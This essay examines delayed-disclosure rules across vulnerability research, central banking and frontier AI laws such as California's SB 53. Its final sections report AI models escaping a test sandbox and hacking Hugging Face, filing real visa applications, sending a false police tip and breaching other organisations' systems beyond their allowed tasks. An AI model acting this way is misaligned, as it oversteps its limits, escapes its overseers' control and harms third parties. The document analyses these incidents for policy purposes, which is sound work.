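A deadline can speed up a vendor that has the staff to fix a flaw but has given it low priority. In 2026, AI began finding flaws faster than some software maintainers could deal with them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reported that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year.

The AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use its models to find and fix flaws in important software. Much of that software is open source, so anyone can read the code, and volunteers maintain some of it. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 possible flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic sent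 3,225 of the reports directly, and some of those may be false alarms.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, reached a lower figure from the same programme's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave its count of the 7,349 entries:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
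| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The German website KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explained why the two totals differ. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is therefore the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws.

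Many of the unpatched flaws were probably still within their deadlines. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

The quality of the reports is also a problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Maintainers also rated the flaws as less serious than Anthropic's model Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

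According to KIberblick, since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. The project decided that keeping these flaws confidential was not worth the extra work. Other projects may do the same if the number of reports keeps growing.

The backlog also delays the start of the disclosure period. Anthropic says it has confirmed some flaws that it has not reported because it lacks the capacity, and no deadline applies until it reports them. Meanwhile, other people can find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

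### A record that reveals almost nothing

Anthropic's ledger is a version of Project Zero's announcements that reveals less. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the description, and changing even one word would produce a different hash. After sending the report, Anthropic adds how serious it thinks the flaw is. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the description.

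This method could suit AI evaluation results that are too sensitive even to summarise, but a hash can't show that a developer has recorded everything it found. It also doesn't prove when the developer found something, unless the developer publishes the hash promptly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists only a few large updates, and Anthropic acknowledges that the commitment date can be earlier than the date it first published the hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders never learn what it described.

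### Shorter deadlines

Google and Anthropic both shortened their deadlines in response to the rise of AI. Silvanovich argued that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaws independently. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for 30 days after a patch gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic also cut its deadlines because rediscovery had become more likely (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

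Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026) gives Project Zero's new dates, and EconoTimes' *Google Project Zero Sets 30-Day Vulnerability Disclosure Deadline for 2028* (2026) reported the end of the extra 30 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's new periods, which apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

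| | Previous period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 |
| Project Zero, wait after a patch | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, wait before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about the value of secrecy after a patch. Project Zero is probably right that secrecy won't stop attackers who use AI to study patches. Anthropic's 30 days of secrecy may still protect users from less capable attackers, but that benefit will shrink as better AI tools spread.

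Disclosure policies also differ on exceptions. Silvanovich wrote that rules requiring negotiation with vendors were becoming unmanageable because there were so many reports. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and may change deadlines in unusual circumstances. Flexibility makes sense when a repair involves a power grid or an internet standard, but a maintainer who expects an extension has less reason to hurry.

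*AI找漏洞太快* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Anthropic had let some serious flaws pass the old 90-day limit without publishing them. Anthropic gave the software's maintainers another 30 days and said it would start publishing the unfixed flaws on 1 January 2027.

Those publications will test Project Zero's argument that releasing unfixed flaws does little harm. The team had done so only 95 times by July 2025, whereas thousands of Anthropic's reports still have no patch. AI has also made it easier to turn a description of a flaw into an attack. But keeping the flaws secret isn't safe either if attackers can find them with their own models. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, although maintainers had already patched many of the 442.

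Sending a tested fix with each report would help a volunteer more than a shorter deadline, which doesn't give them more time for repairs. Anthropic says it includes a possible patch when it has one, and that it tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. That is considerate, but it means that flaws still waiting to be reported have no deadline yet.

### A discovery with no release date

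Some weaknesses can't be fixed with an ordinary update. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods.

The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, are withholding their methods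 and the exact dates of their discoveries, and gave no date for releasing any of this.

People can follow the advice to switch without knowing how the weaknesses work, so the companies were able to publish the warning and keep the method secret. A fixed date for releasing the method would be hard to choose, because some organisations will take years to switch and some old devices may never do so. If the weaknesses let someone decrypt messages, publishing the method could even expose messages that an eavesdropper recorded before the sender switched.

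The companies could still have promised to review the secrecy on a set date, or after critical systems had moved to the new standards. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, the secret may not last long, and organisations that are slow to switch would benefit from knowing which of their systems to replace first.

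Outsiders also can't check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses promptly, because the discovery dates are secret. Publishing a hash of the findings and the correspondence with the government would have created a record to check later, without revealing anything now. Such a record would be especially useful here because the NSA both protects American systems and gathers foreign intelligence, so it could have reasons to prefer a longer period of secrecy than most users would.

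### Flaws in AI models

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI developers need similar arrangements for flaws that outsiders find in their models. They proposed a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

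The legal promise matters more for AI than for much ordinary software. A researcher can often study a program on a private computer, but many AI models run only on the developer's machines, so the developer can close the account of anyone whose tests it objects to. The developer also decides which flaws its programme covers. A version of Anthropic's policy on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, excludes problems with the content of a model's answers and gives a separate address for reporting jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

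Repairs are also less certain for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the faulty code and test that the flaw has gone, but after an AI developer retrains a model or adds a filter, a slightly different request may still produce the same behaviour. Waiting for a fix could therefore delay publication forever, while a fixed deadline might release instructions for triggering the flaw that still work. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the type of failure, the models affected and how well the developer's remedy worked, and to withhold the exact method while it remains dangerous.

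When a remedy works, a developer that runs its own model can apply the remedy for every user at once, which largely removes the long wait for people to install updates. The wait remains for models that people can download, because the developer can't change or recall their copies.

The same weakness may also affect several developers' models. Publishing 30 days after telling only one developer would leave the others exposed, so they need to be told during the confidential period. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* supports a process for developers to share significant risks and ways to reduce them. However, Project Zero generally refuses to show its reports to third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. A shared system would need a strict list of recipients, and a single deadline for everybody because the slowest developer could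 otherwise delay publication.

Outsiders can't set a deadline for a weakness that only the developer knows about, as is the case for many findings from a developer's own evaluations, especially of unreleased models. Anthropic can publish a flaw it finds in curl whether or not the maintainer is ready, but it is both the finder and the vendor of a flaw it finds in Claude. An employee could reveal the finding, at some personal risk. Otherwise, a deadline would have to come from a law or from an outside evaluator whose contract guarantees the right to publish.

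## Delayed publication by central banks

In 2010 the US Congress set a deadline of this kind for the American central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which must disclose the name of each borrowing bank about two years after the loan. The Fed also publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Both delays keep information secret while its release could do damage and then let the public judge it, much as Thompson proposed. Economists' studies of both delays offer unusually good evidence of how people behave when they expect a secret to come out.

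### Why banks hide their borrowing

A bank makes loans that last for years but funds them with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. The *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, explains that if too many customers withdraw at once, even a bank whose assets are worth more than its debts can run out of cash, because it can't sell its loans quickly. The Fed lends to banks in this position through its discount window, which dates from 1913. The loans are short, often overnight, and the bank must pledge assets as collateral.

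A bank run can now be extremely fast. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, note that customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

Outsiders who learn that a bank has borrowed can't easily tell whether it has a brief shortage of cash or is about to fail. Cautious depositors will withdraw their money in either case, and their withdrawals may bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Many banks therefore avoid the discount window even when it is the cheapest source of money, a reluctance that economists call stigma.

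The Fed's rules once made the stigma of borrowing from it worse. From the mid-1960s until 2003, it lent at a rate below its target for market rates, and a bank had to show that it could not get the money elsewhere. Since 2003, sound banks have paid more than the target rate and have not had to show that they couldn't borrow elsewhere.

### The lawsuits and the two-year rule

The Fed named no discount window borrowers for almost a century. *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (Kleymenova, 2013) reports that lending through the window rose from an average of $170 million a week before the financial crisis to about $30.8 billion between August 2007 and December 2009. Bloomberg News and Fox News requested the lending records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. The Fed argued that publishing names would deter banks from borrowing and so undermine financial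 stability. The Fed lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal on 21 March 2011. The Fed released the records ten days later.

By then Congress had already required the Fed to disclose new loans after two years, under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. For each loan, the Fed publishes the borrower, the dates, the interest rate and information about the collateral, according to its page *Quarterly Transaction Data*. American Banker's *Fed Reveals Which Banks Borrowed from Discount Window*, a report on the first regular release in 2012, called the two-year lag a compromise. The lag was meant to make the information too old to affect markets much. A bank can't extend it by giving reasons, as a chemical manufacturer can.

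The Fed follows a different timetable for emergency facilities, the special lending programmes it sets up in a crisis. It names their borrowers one year after the programme's authorisation ends (Federal Reserve, 2020).

| Record | When the Fed publishes it |
|---|---|
| Total lending, without names | Every week |
| Each discount window loan, with the borrower's name | About two years after the loan |
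| Each emergency loan, with the borrower's name | One year after the programme's authorisation ends |
| Transcripts of interest-rate meetings | After about five years |

The Bank Term Funding Program, which the Fed launched after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, shows how the emergency timetable works. Bloomberg's *Fed to Publish New Emergency Loan Totals This Week Without Naming Names* (2023) reported that the programme was due to end on 11 March 2024, so the Fed would name borrowers a year after that. Banks could therefore expect two years of secrecy if they borrowed in the first week, but only one year if they borrowed in the last. ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bankers' trade publication, reported that the Fed released all 9,812 transactions in March 2025.

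The emergency rule avoids naming early borrowers while other banks still need the programme. But if the Fed extends a programme, it also extends the secrecy of its own lending. The discount window's timetable doesn't have this weakness, because it runs from the date of each loan.

### What happened when the names came out

The March 2011 release was a useful test because banks had taken out the loans expecting permanent secrecy. Kleymenova compared 197 publicly traded banks that had borrowed with similar banks that had not, leaving out eight of the largest. The loans were made between March 2008 and March 2010, so most of the information was one to three years old.

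Over four trading days, the borrowers' shares gained about 1.1% relative to those of the other banks, after allowing for movements in the whole market. In the following two quarters, the borrowers also paid about 1.16 percentage points less interest on new bonds, relative to the comparison group. However, among banks that had used only the discount window and not the Fed's separate lending auctions, the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares widened for those that had borrowed most or most often, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth.

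Despite this mild reception, the borrowers became more cautious. They held more cash and other liquid assets, reduced their share of risky assets, and borrowed less from other banks. Kleymenova interprets this as an effort to avoid needing the discount window again, because the Dodd-Frank Act had made future disclosure certain. But banks that had nearly run out of cash in 2008 had reason to hold more of it anyway, so the comparison can't fully separate the two motives.

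Investors may not react as well to other releases either. Every bank in the study had survived the crisis, so investors learned in 2011 that a bank had needed help in 2008 and had recovered. They would have learned only that it needed help if the release had come during the crisis.

### Stigma with and without names

Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending*, examined what happened to banks when they borrowed, while their names were still secret. They had data on 42,726 loans to 2,958 borrowers between 2003 and 2019. Share prices did not generally fall after a loan, and during the financial crisis they rose by about 1% over three days.

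The paper also tested whether bank examiners punished banks for borrowing. Many banks alternate between an examiner from the Fed, who could learn about discount window loans, and one from their state, who normally could not. Fed examiners were no more likely than state examiners to downgrade a bank after it borrowed.

Yet the loans were a sign of trouble, since borrowers defaulted about three times as often as other banks with similar public characteristics. Beyhaghi and Gerlach conclude that the Fed had hidden the borrowing from markets, and that secrecy might sustain the stigma because bankers could not see that borrowers came to no harm. That explanation has been less convincing since 2012, because bankers can now look up each quarter's borrowers and see what became of them, but the stigma remains.

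Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar measured the stigma of borrowing from the discount window by looking for banks that paid more to borrow elsewhere. They found clear evidence of it between 2014 and 2024, especially among smaller banks. In the year after First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, American banks with less than $50 billion in assets paid more than the Fed's rate on about half of their overnight borrowing from other institutions. On those loans they paid an average of 0.13 percentage points more. Most banks that paid extra could have borrowed from the Fed instead. During the turmoil of March 2023, the collateral such a bank had already pledged to the Fed would have covered, on average, three-quarters of the money it borrowed at the higher rate.

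The stigma of borrowing from the discount window was strong before anybody expected borrowers' names to come out. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, found that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points extra to avoid the window, and 1.26 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Some bankers still blame disclosure under the two-year rule. In a press release distributed by Publicnow (2024), a speaker says that bankers described the disclosures as a significant source of stigma despite the lag.

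In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), the law professor Hal Scott doubts that the newer measurements show stigma. He argues that a bank may reasonably pay more for loans from other banks because they need no collateral. He adds that the market in which Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar found the premium has become small, and that few of its transactions take place above the Fed's rate. The three reply that most of what banks pledge to the Fed is of little use elsewhere, so pledging it costs them almost nothing.

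Scott's better argument is that delayed naming doesn't stop banks from borrowing in an acute crisis. Discount window lending rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March 2023 to $152 billion on 15 March, although every borrower knew that the Fed would eventually name it. Silicon Valley Bank also tried to borrow, but operational problems and collateral rules got in its way. Delayed naming could still make banks wait too long to borrow, but these totals can't show whether it does.

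*Does the Stock Market Stigmatize Banks that Borrow from the Fed?* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar, November 2026) also provides evidence against the naming rule as the cause of stigma. It compares the discount window with the emergency programme of 2023. According to EconoTimes' *New York Fed study finds bank borrowing stigma differs by facility* (2026), investors became more sensitive to a bank's weaknesses after its first discount window loan during the March run, but the researchers detected no such change after a first loan from the emergency programme. Banks that borrowed that month could expect the Fed to name them about two years later whichever facility they used, so the naming date can't explain the difference.

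The two-year rule probably adds to the stigma, but nobody has measured how much. It took effect for all banks at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The gain in accountability is just as hard to measure, though people clearly use the data. Ackon and Ennis (2017), in *The Fed's Discount Window*, described more than 16,000 loans from the published records, and ABA Banking Journal analyzed the records released in 2025 and found that credit unions had also been active borrowers.

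### Proposals since the 2023 failures

Reformers have focused more on the weekly totals than on the names of borrowers. The Fed used to report discount window lending by region each week, so a sudden rise in a region with only a few large banks could suggest who had borrowed. In 2020 it began reporting these loans only as a national total, although Beyhaghi and Gerlach found no sign that investors had acted on such clues up to 2019. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned in March 2026 that markets might still detect borrowing from the weekly figures, in her speech *Liquidity Resiliency, Financial Stability, and the Role of the Federal Reserve*, as published by InsuranceNewsNet.

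A bill that Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in May 2026 would require the Fed to review its weekly reporting and study further ways to reduce stigma. Warner's summary of the bill lists no change to the two-year rule. The bill would also require banks with more than $100 billion in assets to take out a test loan every quarter, and those with $10 billion to $100 billion to do so twice a year.

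Regular test loans could make the list of borrowers that the Fed eventually publishes less revealing, since a healthy bank would appear on it as often as a weak one. But the Fed also publishes the size and length of each loan, which makes tests fairly easy to recognise. ABA Banking Journal has already sorted past borrowers into those that were testing and those that needed money, and found more that needed money. The requirement would also exempt banks with under $10 billion in assets, although stigma seems to be worst among smaller banks.

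Other proposals would make the discount window a more ordinary part of a bank's plans. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that current rules push banks to use up their other resources first, so that borrowing from the window really does signal trouble. In October, Bautzer (2026) wrote in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* that regulators were expected to count access to the window towards the cash reserves that large banks must hold. This might reduce stigma more than a longer delay would, because it changes what others can infer when a bank borrows. Travis Hill, who chairs the agency that insures bank deposits, favours a similar change but acknowledged in June that the stigma problem was unsolved, according to Ni (2026) in *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing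 toward liquidity*.

### The tapes of the interest-rate committee

Secrecy is usually hard to study because private conversations leave no record to compare with public ones. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is a rare exception. Its members are the Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its regional banks. For years, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased.

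Federal Reserve staff had kept transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee meetings going back to the 1970s. Members learned of this in 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later ones after a delay of about five years. Researchers could then compare what members had said when they expected no verbatim record to survive with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

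*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tests for two opposite effects of transparency. Committee members who expect their words to be read may prepare more carefully (discipline), but they may also avoid saying anything that could make them look foolish or out of step (conformity).

A simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 would be misleading, because the economy changed too. The study therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members still have reputations to make, so the prospect of publication should affect them more. If they changed their behaviour more than their colleagues did at the same meetings, the state of the economy is a less likely explanation. The study measured the changes with software that groups words into topics by how often they occur together, and by counting features such as questions and references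 to numbers.

They found both effects, in different parts of the meeting. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, which suggests better preparation. When it moved on to setting interest rates, they spoke less, asked fewer questions and kept closer to the subjects that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, raised.

Hansen and colleagues judged the net effect by measuring influence, meaning how far the topics one member raised turned up in what others said later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that discipline outweighed conformity. This is reasonable evidence that newer members contributed more useful information, but it doesn't establish that the committee set better interest rates. Members who ask fewer questions may also leave mistakes unchallenged, and the data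 wouldn't show this.

The transcripts also can't show whether members moved their disagreements outside the meetings. The economist Charles Calomiris (2020) argues from the voting record that they did. Fed governors voted against the committee's decision 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993, a fall from more than five a year to one every five years. Regional presidents cast the other 72 dissenting votes in the later period.

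The transcripts are probably not the whole cause of the sharp fall in dissents. The Fed published members' votes long before the transcripts came out, so a governor who wanted to hide a disagreement already had a reason not to dissent. The committee also began announcing its interest-rate decisions immediately in 1994, which may have made a united vote seem more important. But Calomiris does identify a gap in the evidence. If governors settled their differences by telephone before each meeting, the published record would show well-prepared, harmonious meetings, and historians would miss the most important discussions.

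A five-year delay protects the committee's immediate work, but members still speak less freely than when they expected no release. Investors can't trade on a five-year-old remark, but the person who made it may still be in office or looking for another post, and people who test AI models might be cautious for similar reasons. Hansen and colleagues could compare only meetings whose members expected no transcript with meetings whose members expected one after about five years, so their experiment can't show whether a ten-year delay would have preserved more questions or a two-year delay would have discouraged more.

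### A complete record in official hands

The Fed can more easily keep a promise of later release than most organisations that hold safety findings. It makes every discount window loan itself, so it has a complete list, and each borrower has its own record. A statute sets when the loan data must be released. A missing quarterly release would be obvious, unlike a late result from a trial with no recorded completion date.

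The committee's meetings are also easy to record in full because they happen in one room at known times. The five-year date for the transcripts is less secure than the date for the loans because it is the Fed's own policy, but federal records law limits what an agency may destroy. That protection matters because committee members in 1993 had assumed that the tapes no longer existed. If the staff had erased everything once the minutes were finished, the committee could have promised to publish its past records in full and had nothing to release.

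## What frontier AI laws publish and when

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets no date for publishing the incident reports that developers file with the state, whereas the Federal Reserve has to name its borrowers after about two years. SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. They report confidentially to the state on serious incidents and on the risks of models they use internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has its own reporting rules.

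### California's timetable

SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The deadlines below come from the law's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
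|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a large developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Always available, with important changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | The public | Before or at deployment |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
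| Summary of catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies |
| Anonymised, aggregated report on incidents | The Legislature and the Governor | Every year from 1 January 2027 |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

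Smaller developers need to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Publishing anything beyond these summaries is voluntary, so a reader may learn that a model passed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons without seeing the questions or the scores.

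The transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available for others to use. Giving it to outside testers doesn't count as deployment. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own engineers can therefore postpone the report indefinitely. The quarterly summaries partly fill this gap, but only the state receives them.

### Records with no release date

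Developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the center's web page (Cal OES). Both are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state records. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even these copies may omit passages that companies describe as trade secrets.

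The state restricts access to the internal-use summaries even more tightly. The provision on sharing doesn't mention them, and the office must limit them to staff with a specific need to know.

The exemption from the records act has no end date, so an incident report filed in 2027 will still be exempt in 2047 unless the Legislature changes the law. Nothing else in SB 53 requires the state or the developer to publish these documents later. A chemical company, by contrast, has to ask for another ten years if it wants to keep its information confidential.

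The law lets a developer redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The redactions do not expire at that point, but the developer may then destroy the original. If the Legislature decided in 2033 to release passages redacted in 2027, the originals might no longer exist.

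SB 53 also does not assign any agency to review redactions when developers make them. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the unredacted originals could serve as evidence in a lawsuit. But someone would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was improper, and the redacted text may contain the information that would give them one.

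California's constitution requires any law that limits access to official records to include findings on what interest the limit protects and why. The Legislature made such findings for this law, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). So it decided on the secrecy openly, which is part of what Thompson asked of a democracy. But it decided once for all future reports, and nobody has to consider later whether the reasons still apply to a particular report.

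### How long the public waits

The annual report is the only scheduled way for outsiders to learn about incidents from the state. The law requires it to be sent to the Legislature and the Governor, but the public should be able to read it too, because California's register of agency reports has a column for a link to each edition. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

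Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident on 10 January 2027, and nobody is in imminent danger.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The developer discovers the incident |
| 25 January 2027 | Last day to report it to the Office of Emergency Services |
| No deadline | The office reviews the report |
| 1 January 2028 | The next annual report is due and includes the incident if the office has reviewed it |
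| No date | The developer's own report becomes public |

The public waits almost a year to see the incident as part of a total in the annual report. The wait could be longer for an incident that a developer discovers on 20 December 2027. The developer has until 4 January 2028 to file, three days after the annual report is due, so the incident might not appear until January 2029. A slow review could add another year.

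Anonymity will be difficult to maintain because so few companies train models of this size. Any detailed description could identify the developer, especially if journalists have already covered the incident, so the office may have to keep its descriptions vague. A count would still show whether incidents were becoming more common. But it wouldn't let anyone judge how a particular company behaved, or give them even a minimal record of each incident to ask about later.

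The first edition may contain very little. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that no case of a model breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

### The Hugging Face hack

In the best-known of those cases, in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain them. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) attributed the escape to a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards.

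SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the hack. Pho (2026) reported the state's position that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The disclosure apparently came very soon after the hack, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of it. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, and later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

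The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them depend on serious harm.

| Part of the definition | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No harm on that scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no death or injury |
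| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth part of the definition is the closest fit, but it requires deception, and a model can break through a technical barrier without deceiving anybody. It also excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion may not cover OpenAI's security evaluation, because a test of hacking ability isn't necessarily a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. Even if the models did use deception, OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition is loose enough that a company that wants to avoid reporting can probably find grounds to do so.

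State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the narrower law a mistake, according to Pho. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. The definition's emphasis on physical harm has some justification, because it spares the state many minor reports. But escapes that hurt nobody are often the most useful warnings, because they show how the safeguards fail while there is still time to improve them.

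### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to Constantin, it proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

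This would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, but it would miss other incidents that developers reported in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The model crossed an important boundary without breaking into anything or exposing anyone's data.

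Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a roughly two-month delay. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic might have met it even if the law had covered the incident. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill described the deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would have been much stricter. Counting from discovery is fairer to a company that investigates honestly, but it doesn't penalise a company that fails to look for incidents.

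OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta collected these examples, which concern notice to victims and to the public. SB 53 sets no deadline for either kind of notice. Even when an incident meets its definition, the law doesn't specifically require the developer to warn the organisation that its model attacked.

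### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Its obligations and definitions originally differed markedly from those in California's law, but the state amended it in March 2026. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the amendment aligned it with California's law. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

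Both states require an incident report within 72 hours but define an incident in essentially the same way as California. A shorter deadline would not have led to a report on the Hugging Face hack if the definition still excluded it. For incidents that do qualify, a report filed within 72 hours will often be incomplete, since a company may need weeks to reconstruct what a group of agents did.

KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, found that under the California, New York and Illinois laws, the public can read about a developer's safety protocols and risk assessments, while reports of critical safety incidents go to the state. The similarity suggests that people in New York and Illinois, like those in California, will find it easier to read a company's safety plan than its incident reports.

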